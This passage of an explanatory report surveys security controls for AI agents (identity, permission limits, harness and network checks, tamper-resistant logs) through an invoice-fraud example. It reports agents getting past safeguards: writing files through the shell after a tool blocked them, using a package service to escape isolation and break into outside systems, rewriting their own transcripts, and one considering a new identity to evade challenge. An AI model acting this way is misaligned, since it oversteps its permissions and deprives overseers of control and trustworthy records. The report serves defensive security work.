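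If agent 7 creates a helper, the kernel issues the helper its own card. The helper's permissions can't exceed agent 7's, its card can't outlast agent 7's, and revoking agent 7's card revokes the helper's. AgentKernel also records where each item in an agent's memory came from. The account number from the forged email should still be labeled untrusted in June. However, Zou and colleagues acknowledge that carefully written text could blur the boundary between sources and get too lenient a label.

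The registry is a single point of failure because anyone who steals its signing key can forge a card for any agent. Like a wrapper, the kernel must also be the agent's only route to models, tools and storage. Zou and colleagues base their case for AgentKernel's security properties on its design. They report no attack tests and leave machine-checked proofs to later work.

### Limits and refusals that survive a restart

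A lasting identifier lets an investigator connect a payment that agent 7 misdirects in June with a similar one in March, even if the agent's credential and model have changed in between. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) compares such an identifier to the process number that an operating system gives each running program, which lets an administrator restrict or stop one program without affecting the others.

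Limits also need to be tied to an identity that persists across sessions. Suppose agent 7 may pay out 10,000 euros a day, and it has paid 9,000 when its harness crashes. If the payment service counts by session, the restarted agent can pay another 10,000 that day, whereas if it counts by agent, only 1,000 remains. A helper's payments should count towards the same total, or the agent could get around the limit by delegating.

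A record that lasts across sessions also helps with refusals. Suppose the payment service refuses to send the money for invoice 1042 to the account in the email. The agent restarts, no longer has the refusal in its context, and tries again. A service that keeps records only by session would treat this as a first attempt. With a lasting record, the service can detect that it has already refused this payment and send the question to the clerk.

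It makes sense for the service to attach a refusal to the invoice and the new account number, and to apply it to every agent that acts for the company. Applying it only to agent 7 would let the clerk's other agent make the same payment, while blocking everything agent 7 does would leave the rest of Friday's suppliers unpaid. The refusal should end once the clerk has phoned supplier S and confirmed the change, since otherwise an early mistake would block a genuine account permanently.

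### New names are cheap on the open internet

All this works inside a company because the company issues the identifiers. Agent 7 can't register itself as agent 8, and the company knows who is in charge of each agent. The operators of a public website can't stop an agent from registering again under a new name, and they don't know who is in charge of it. In AISI's most serious case, the agent considered adopting a new identity to continue after someone publicly challenged its code.

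Ramil and colleagues design for this open setting and assume that an attacker can copy models and register valid identifiers at almost no cost. One operator can then pose as thousands of agents (a Sybil attack). Banning an agent does little, because its operator can return under another identifier. If a site allows ten requests per agent, an operator with 1,000 agents can make 10,000. The site can give new identifiers fewer privileges until they build up a good record, but this also penalises honest newcomers. A patient attacker can also build up many good records at once.

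Ramil and colleagues protect each identifier with a private key, but the key doesn't show whether two identifiers belong to the same operator, so they also tie each agent to a human owner. But the owner can use an existing identifier such as an email address, and email addresses are also easy to create. Bucci and colleagues warn that an identity may be of no use to you if neither you nor an organisation you belong to has vetted it.

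### Who answers for a short-lived agent

Bucci and colleagues also doubt that an agent's identity matters much after it has caused harm. They ask whether you would care about the other car's identification number if someone drove into the back of yours. An identifier might help you stop an agent, but a malicious operator can start another that behaves the same way. An agent that exists for seconds can never be the responsible party, so responsibility has to rest with someone else, such as whoever gave the agent its task or supplied the model.

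An agent can't pay compensation or fear punishment, but its identifier could still be useful if something reliably connected it to a person or organisation. Similarly, a car's identification number is useful after a crash because a register connects it to an owner.

South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose such a connection. If supplier S used an agent to announce new bank details, the process might look like this:

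1. An employee of supplier S signs in to a login service, which issues a token identifying the employee.
2. The employee registers the agent with that service, and the agent gets a token describing it.
3. The employee signs a third token that refers to the other two and states what the agent may do and until when.
4. The company that owes the money checks that the three tokens belong together and that the third one covers changes to bank details.

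A fraudster could obtain three valid tokens, but they would lead to the fraudster's account instead of supplier S's. The company can detect this if it recorded supplier S's account when they first did business and nobody has stolen that account since. With a new supplier, the company has to rely on how carefully the login service checks identities. South and colleagues allow anything from an email account to a more robust digital identity, so the scheme can provide strong protection against a determined fraudster or almost none.

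Chan and colleagues show how identifiers might help police find a user who commits crimes through an agent. In their scenario, a user tells an agent to make scam calls, and the agent creates helpers through several AI providers. The telephone company stores each helper's identifier with the record of the call. When victims complain, the police follow the links from the helpers to the original agent, and its provider identifies the user. Chan and colleagues concede that the police might also identify the user from internet addresses, only more slowly.

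The scammer could also avoid the system by running the agents on a private computer or choosing a provider that doesn't issue identifiers. Pasting an old conversation into a new session would break the link between them, and one user could lend an identifier to another. Chan and colleagues suggest that services ask for identifiers where agents can do the most harm, such as when they make large payments or contact people. For users who run their own agents, they suggest an automated issuer modelled on Let's Encrypt, which gives websites free security certificates. But Let's Encrypt verifies only that the applicant controls a web domain. An equally easy check for agents would keep the internet open to everyone, but it would also make identities easy to replace again.

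Finding the responsible person doesn't settle how much blame they deserve. Bucci and colleagues think it can be unfair to hold the user responsible, because an agent may do something harmful in response to an innocent request. A signed delegation would at least show whether the agent went beyond what the user had allowed.

There is little evidence yet of how well such systems work in practice. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) said it was too early to judge whether they would be effective or practical at scale.

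### The privacy cost

An identifier that lets services recognise a harmful agent also lets them track harmless agents. Chan and colleagues compare this to the cookies that track people across websites. A personal assistant that books doctor's appointments, compares loans and buys gifts would leave a detailed record of its user's life, even if no service knew the user's name. The times of its requests might be enough to identify the user. If the provider keeps a database that matches identifiers to users, hackers could steal it or a government could demand it.

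Besides enabling surveillance, an identifier could let advertisers or political groups target one person's assistant and influence what it recommends. Services could rank users by their agents' records and unfairly turn some away. If a criminal steals an identifier, its owner may be held responsible for the criminal's actions, so Chan and colleagues warn against treating an identifier as conclusive evidence.

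Agents can limit what their credentials reveal. South and colleagues suggest giving an assistant separate credentials for work and private life, and using credentials that disclose only the facts a service needs. Zhou built a version of the capability-bound certificate that can prove an agent has an approved set of tools without listing them. Verifying the proof took 13.8 milliseconds, about 142 times as long as the basic check but still short compared with most tool calls.

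Hiding details about an agent doesn't help much if it shows every service the same identifier. In the framework by Ramil and colleagues, an agent can withhold almost everything except its identifier, so two services can still compare their records of it. Using a different identifier for each service would prevent this, but it would also make harmful agents harder to stop. Chan and colleagues describe an agent that malfunctions and disrupts several services at once. The reports all contain the same identifier, so the provider realises that one agent is responsible.

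The provider could issue a separate identifier for each service and keep a private list of which identifiers belong together. Services could then report problems without being able to track anyone. But the provider would still know every service the agent had used, and the list would be as attractive to hackers and governments as the database of users.

A persistent, logged identity is easier to justify for agent 7, which does only company business and whose employer already keeps payment records, although the log also shows a good deal about how the clerk works. It is much harder to justify for a personal assistant that looks up train times. Chan and colleagues recommend that services continue to serve agents without identifiers, perhaps with a limit on how many requests they can make.

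## Fitting these controls to existing security tools

A company that gives agent 7 an identity will usually register that identity with security tools it already owns. Most of these tools look for intruders, stolen credentials, malformed requests or malicious software. When agent 7 pays invoice 1042 into a fraudster's account, they may find none of these.

| Existing tool | What it checks or records | What it misses when credentials and calls are valid | Agent-level control that fills the gap |
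|---|---|---|---|
| Identity and access management | Who logs in and which applications they may use | What the agent has read since it logged in | A separate agent identity and a permission ceiling for each task |
| Privileged-access management, which lends out powerful credentials | Who borrowed a credential and for how long | A harmful use that the loan permits | A capability for one approved invoice |
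| API gateway or web firewall | Tokens, request formats, known attack patterns | A well-formed account number that isn't supplier S's | A comparison with the supplier's record |
| Endpoint detection | Files, processes and connections on a machine | The request or document that led to an action | A harness log that links each call to its task |
| Data-loss prevention | Recognisable confidential data leaving the company | Reworded secrets, and payments that contain no secrets | Labels that stay with the data |
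| Central security log (SIEM) | Events that other tools send to it | Actions that no tool recorded properly | An activity record from the harness and the services |
| Sandbox | Which files, programs and networks the agent can reach | Harm done through a service the agent needs | A check on every call |
| Outbound network filter | Where connections go | A harmful request to an approved destination | A check on recipients and amounts |
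| Model-level filter | The text going into and out of the model | A believable lie with no hidden instruction | A rule about the action itself |

Much of this table is inferred from how the tools work, because researchers have published little about how they perform against agents with valid credentials. Endpoint detection is the best documented of these tools. *ADR* (2026) points out that when an agent writes a file, an endpoint detection tool records the write but not the user's request or the agent's reasoning. It therefore can't distinguish an agent stealing passwords from one saving a settings file.

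A security tool may not recognise that an agent is running. An agent keeps a connection to a remote service open and runs commands between messages, but *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) argues that this behaviour doesn't distinguish it from ordinary software on a developer's computer. Hegelich and colleagues cite a case from late 2026 in which a defence contractor connected a personal coding agent with administrator credentials to an unclassified Pentagon network. The agent ran for two months and sent passwords and a map of the network to an outside website.

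Model-level filters can miss attacks or block legitimate work. Hegelich and colleagues compared a list of forbidden text patterns with a small language model acting as a judge. The list blocked 43.9% of attacks and no legitimate coding work. The judge blocked every attack, but also 98.3% of the legitimate work. A larger model would presumably do much better, as Claude Code's reviewer did. But *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* warns that an attacker can combine an attack on the model with one on its filter to get past both.

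### Where the payment could stop

Suppose the fraudster's email contains no hidden text and agent 7 treats it as genuine. The agent holds a general payment token instead of a capability for this invoice.

| Point in the payment | What happens | Stopped or only recorded? |
|---|---|---|
| The email reaches the agent | The model-level filter finds no instruction to remove | Usually neither |
| The harness obtains a credential | The identity and privileged-access systems correctly identify agent 7 and the clerk | Recorded |
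| The model writes the call | A harness check can compare the account with the one on file | Can be stopped |
| The request leaves the machine | The sandbox, endpoint tool, network filter and data-loss tool find an ordinary connection to the payment service | Recorded |
| The request reaches the gateway | The token and the format are valid | Recorded |
| The payment service handles it | The service can also compare the account with the one on file | Can be stopped |
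| The bank receives the order | The bank may notice that the account holder isn't supplier S | Sometimes stopped |
| The log reaches the SIEM | A rule may raise an alert about a new account | Recorded, unless the payment is still on hold |

A simple precaution for the case in the last row is to hold every first payment to a new account for a day, so that someone has time to cancel it after an alert. Without the hold, the alert only helps the investigation.

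Neither comparison helps if the agent has already changed the account on file, so the company has to control that edit separately.

The existing tools still help against other attacks. If the agent followed instructions in hidden text to upload supplier S's prices to an unknown server, the network filter could block the connection.

### Why the harness and the network need separate checks

A harness can distinguish a payment from a lookup and read the account number, but it can only check calls that pass through it. If the agent runs a script that opens its own connection, the harness may never receive a call to check. A network filter covers that connection too if all traffic has to pass through the filter, but it can usually read only the destination because the rest is encrypted. Silverlock notes that a network filter can apply rules about recipients or operations only if the protocol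 exposes them or the company decrypts the traffic at a point it trusts.

Experiments on coding agents show why harness checks need a network filter behind them. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. The web-fetching tools in Claude Code and Gemini CLI check whether an address is internal, but a shell command reached an internal machine in all three products. Gemini CLI's file tool also blocks writes outside the project folder, but in all five runs where a real model chose the steps, the agent wrote the file through the shell. In four of those runs, it did so after the file tool had blocked the write.

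A network filter has the opposite weakness. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) tested four general-purpose assistants. Only Nvidia's NemoClaw stopped the agent from fetching an arbitrary web page. But even NemoClaw let the agent send an unsolicited message to a stranger, presumably because the message went through the chat service the agent was supposed to use.

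*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a more serious case, from internal tests at OpenAI with some of the model's safeguards switched off. The agents couldn't connect to the internet directly, but they could reach a shared service for downloading software packages. They got this service to make outside requests for them and used it to pass messages between runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate. The agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster. The package service was a confused deputy, and a filter that approved connections to it couldn't prevent its misuse.

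The two checks should also fail for different reasons. If each one misses 1% of harmful requests, and their failures are independent, only 0.01% get past both. If they share faulty code for reading addresses, the second check may add nothing. Silverlock therefore recommends separate implementations where possible, so that a bug in the harness or a mistake in the network settings disables only one check.

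The two checks can't be completely independent, because both need the task's rules and the current state of any restrictions, such as those the Trust Ratchet adds. If this shared information is unavailable, both should refuse the action. Refusing after a failure is practical, at least for automatic reviewers. Li and colleagues simulated crashes, malformed answers and other faults in the models that review actions for Claude Code and Codex CLI, and the action was blocked in all ten tests. But if the shared rules are wrong, for example by listing the fraudster's account as supplier S's, both checks will enforce the mistake.

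### What to record

An investigator should be able to ask what agent 7 did, and also what any agent has done for the clerk. Silverlock argues that ordinary application logs often can't answer either question, because they don't separate a read from a deletion or connect an action to a person. A useful record of the attempt to pay invoice 1042 might contain:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Task and template | Friday's payment run, from the weekly template |
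| Person and agent | The clerk, agent 7 |
| Operation | Create one payment |
| Values that determine its effect | Invoice 1042, 1,840 euros, the full account number |
| Source of those values | Amount from the invoice database, account from an outside email |
| Component that decided | The harness |
| Rule and decision | Payee rule, version 3: refused |
| Permissions in force | The version number of the task's current restrictions |
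| Outcome and time | Not sent, Friday 10:42 |
| Linking number | The same number in the harness, network and payment logs |

The recipient's account number is easy to leave out of a log. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) points out that AIMS, the draft internet standard for agent identity, requires a log to record the requested action but not details such as the recipient. A log that met this minimum could show that agent 7 paid invoice 1042 on the clerk's behalf without showing who got the money.

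Each entry should also be made when the event happens. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) cites compliance guidance against reconstructing the record after the whole task is complete.

Specialists disagree about how much more to keep. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) asks developers to record the agent's reasoning, including plans it rejected. Silverlock thinks a log can be useful without all the prompts and reasoning. *ADR* collects users' prompts because they show what the user wanted, which the endpoint tool can't show. But *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* warns that a complete log could hold personal data and the contents of tokens, which would make it worth stealing. For payments, a reference to the email that supplied the account number is probably enough, if the company keeps the email itself under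 its usual access rules. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) suggests different views for different readers. An auditor might need the versions of the rules, while supplier S should see only the payments that involve it.

### Why the agent's own account isn't enough

An agent's explanation of a payment can repeat the error that caused the payment. If agent 7 treats the forged email as genuine, it will report that it paid supplier S. An attacker can also influence the explanation, so Silverlock allows the model's reports to supplement the log but not replace it.

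The files where agents record their work aren't reliable either. Li and colleagues found that Claude Code and Codex CLI could rewrite their own transcripts when the user had turned off permission prompts. The researchers also added a forged entry to a saved session. When the session resumed, all three products presented the entry to the model as a message from the user, in all eight runs for each product. So someone who can edit the file can both hide the agent's past actions and give it new instructions.

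A record can also be wrong without an attack. Claude Code's command for stopping a background task reported success and removed the task from the task list, but the process kept running.

A common protection is a hash chain, in which every log entry includes a fingerprint of the one before it. Anyone who later changes or deletes an entry breaks the chain, unless they can recompute everything after it. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* therefore recommends that someone else hold a recent fingerprint for comparison. The chain still can't reveal a payment that nobody logged. To find such a payment, the company needs a second record that the agent doesn't write, such as the bank statement. If the statement shows 41 payments and the harness log shows 40, one payment either bypassed the harness or was lost from the log.

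### How agents compare with operating systems

Operating systems have long run programs that nobody fully trusts, and they contain many of the protections that agents need. Pirch and colleagues looked for nine of these protections in OpenClaw, a popular assistant that runs on users' own computers, and in three related products. IronClaw is a rewrite that emphasises security, Nanobot has a deliberately small codebase, and NemoClaw runs OpenClaw inside a container.

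NemoClaw had the most complete sandbox and network filter. IronClaw had partial versions of both. It sandboxed the tools it ran directly, but not those on MCP servers, and it had only four broad permissions. Nanobot's sandbox worked only on Linux and was off by default, so the team turned it on. OpenClaw didn't use a sandbox by default. None of the four kept different tools' outputs apart, so text from one tool could influence how the agent used the next.

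Pirch and colleagues then tried 16 attacks, mostly with the recommended settings. They restored each machine to a clean state before every test and used a monitor in its operating system to detect whether the attack worked. They counted an attack as successful if it worked at least once in three attempts. The table leaves out attacks that didn't apply to a product.

| Protection under attack | OpenClaw | IronClaw | Nanobot | NemoClaw |
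|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled tool interface | 2 of 2 succeeded | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Separation of users and skills | 5 of 5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Sandbox | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Network filter | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Protected logs | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 |
| All attacks | 16 of 16 | 7 of 12 | 7 of 15 | 11 of 16 |

NemoClaw's container protected the computer fairly well but didn't protect users from each other. In all four products, one user could get the agent to reveal another user's secret. A company whose clerk and sales team message the same agent should therefore not rely on a sandbox to keep their data apart.

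These tests used an open model, Qwen3.5-122B. With GPT-5.5, successful attacks fell from 16 to 5 on OpenClaw but only from 7 to 6 on IronClaw. Pirch and colleagues conclude that the choice of model makes little difference to many of the attacks. The IronClaw results fit this conclusion better than the OpenClaw results, where GPT-5.5 seems to have compensated for some of the missing protections. But they didn't adapt the OpenClaw attacks to GPT-5.5, so a determined attacker might succeed more often.

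Li and colleagues instead listed 116 mechanisms from operating-system textbooks and searched product documentation, source code and research papers for counterparts in agents. Eleven worked in essentially the same way. Another 26 existed but relied on the model's cooperation or on a check the agent could bypass. Fourteen worked differently, and 65 were missing. The team then tested 25 mechanisms on the three coding agents, all running GPT-6.1 Sol, and changed two verdicts from missing to partly present.

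| Protection | Claude Code | Codex CLI | Gemini CLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| File tool stays inside the project folder with prompts off | No | No | Yes |
| Shell stays inside it with prompts off | No | No | No |
| File tool detects that a file has changed since the agent read it | Yes | No | No |
| Agent can reliably stop a background task | No | Yes | No |
| Parent agent can spot a forged sender name in a sub-agent's report | Yes | No | Yes |
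| Product rejects a forged entry in a saved session | No | No | No |

Sub-agents also inherited their parents' permissions. In all 45 runs, a sub-agent could write outside the project folder if and only if its parent could, so delegation did not narrow access.

Not all of the 65 missing mechanisms are security holes, since they include debugging tools and crash reports. Of the 116 verdicts, 84 rest on the researchers' own analysis. The host computer also supplies some of the missing protections, such as memory limits, but applies them to the agent as a whole. The paper's title is slightly exaggerated, because Ring 0 is the processor mode reserved for the core of an operating system, whereas these agents have the permissions of the person who runs them. That still gives an agent a lot of power if the person is a clerk who can pay suppliers.

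### Do agents need new security principles?

The case for the old principles is that they explain most of what has gone wrong. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* sorted eleven real attacks by the principles they broke, and its table lists least privilege for six of them. Li and colleagues describe prompt injection as a confused deputy problem, and memory poisoning as tampering with an unprotected store. Hegelich and colleagues add that many serious failures in coding agents are ordinary software flaws, such as file paths that lead out of a permitted folder. Pirch and colleagues think combining the protections already present in their four products would make agents safer without any new research.

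It is easier to identify a broken security principle afterwards than to apply it beforehand, because the permissions an agent needs change with each request. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to comment on issue 745 in a software project and then to summarise it. The second task needs different permissions, but by then the agent may have read text written by a stranger. Clearing the agent's memory would be safe but would lose useful work.

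It can also be unclear where to apply a rule. Some agents operate a web browser by clicking and typing, and a rule about clicks can't express "don't pay new accounts". Christodorescu and colleagues describe ceLLMate, a system that applies its rules to the web requests those clicks produce. An existing gateway could help here, since it already handles such requests.

Li and colleagues found no ready-made defence for five problems: agents write their own logs, trust saved sessions, have no reliable clock, receive error messages as free text, and spend money whenever they use computing power. An agent handling a payment run with the wrong date, for example, could pay invoices early. In the researchers' tests, a false date in a note never changed what an agent did, but the agents accepted a false time from a tool in all 15 runs.

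Several of these problems have conventional solutions. The company can keep the log elsewhere, sign saved sessions, set a spending limit and have the harness supply the date. The old principles seem sound, but agents need new methods for turning a request into rules and for tracking data through a model. A small test by Hegelich and colleagues shows how difficult the tracking is. Even an idealised policy that checked each action separately missed 4 of 12 multi-step attacks, and a crude lock that engaged after any untrusted input blocked 10 of 12 legitimate tasks. Their own system, which tracks data in more detail, made no errors on these 24 cases, but they designed both the system and the test.

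### What to adopt first

In May, CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, and agencies from four other countries published *Careful Adoption of Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI) Services*. TechInformed lists the risks it covers as privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, structure, and accountability. It makes sense to begin with privilege and configuration, because a company can inspect a permission but can't verify in advance how a model will behave. For the accounts-payable agent, a reasonable order would be:

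| Step | What supports it |
|---|---|
| 1. Find every agent and give each its own short-lived credential | Mostly judgement. This makes actions traceable, but there is little evidence of how many losses it prevents |
| 2. Remove tools and permissions the task doesn't need | Evidence that models choose excessive power, and the fact that an agent can't use a permission it doesn't have |
| 3. Have the payment service check the account and amount | Evidence from small tests, in which such checks refused every unauthorized payment |
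| 4. Route tool calls through the harness and connections through a network filter | Evidence from product tests that agents get around checks in single tools |
| 5. Store the activity record where the agent can't change it | Evidence that agents can rewrite their own records. The choice of fields is judgement |
| 6. Have a person confirm new bank details by phone | Judgement about fraud, and evidence that people stop reading frequent prompts |
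| 7. Label data and narrow permissions during the task | Benchmark evidence that labels stop attacks, but judgement about how much lost work is acceptable |

The order of these steps is a matter of judgement. Silverlock proposes starting with one limited agent that uses important records, and introducing the credential, both checks and the log together. A company that already has an agent paying invoices should probably do steps 3 and 6 in the first week, since they protect the money directly and don't require a new identity system.

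The activity record can then show which permissions to change. Silverlock suggests flagging a permission for removal when many successful runs never used it, and considering a new one when the same refusal keeps blocking legitimate work. A person should review both kinds of proposal, because an unused permission may be there for a rare emergency, and an attacker can repeat a forbidden request until it looks routine. Any change should apply only to future tasks, so that an agent can't gain permissions during a task by triggering repeated refusals.
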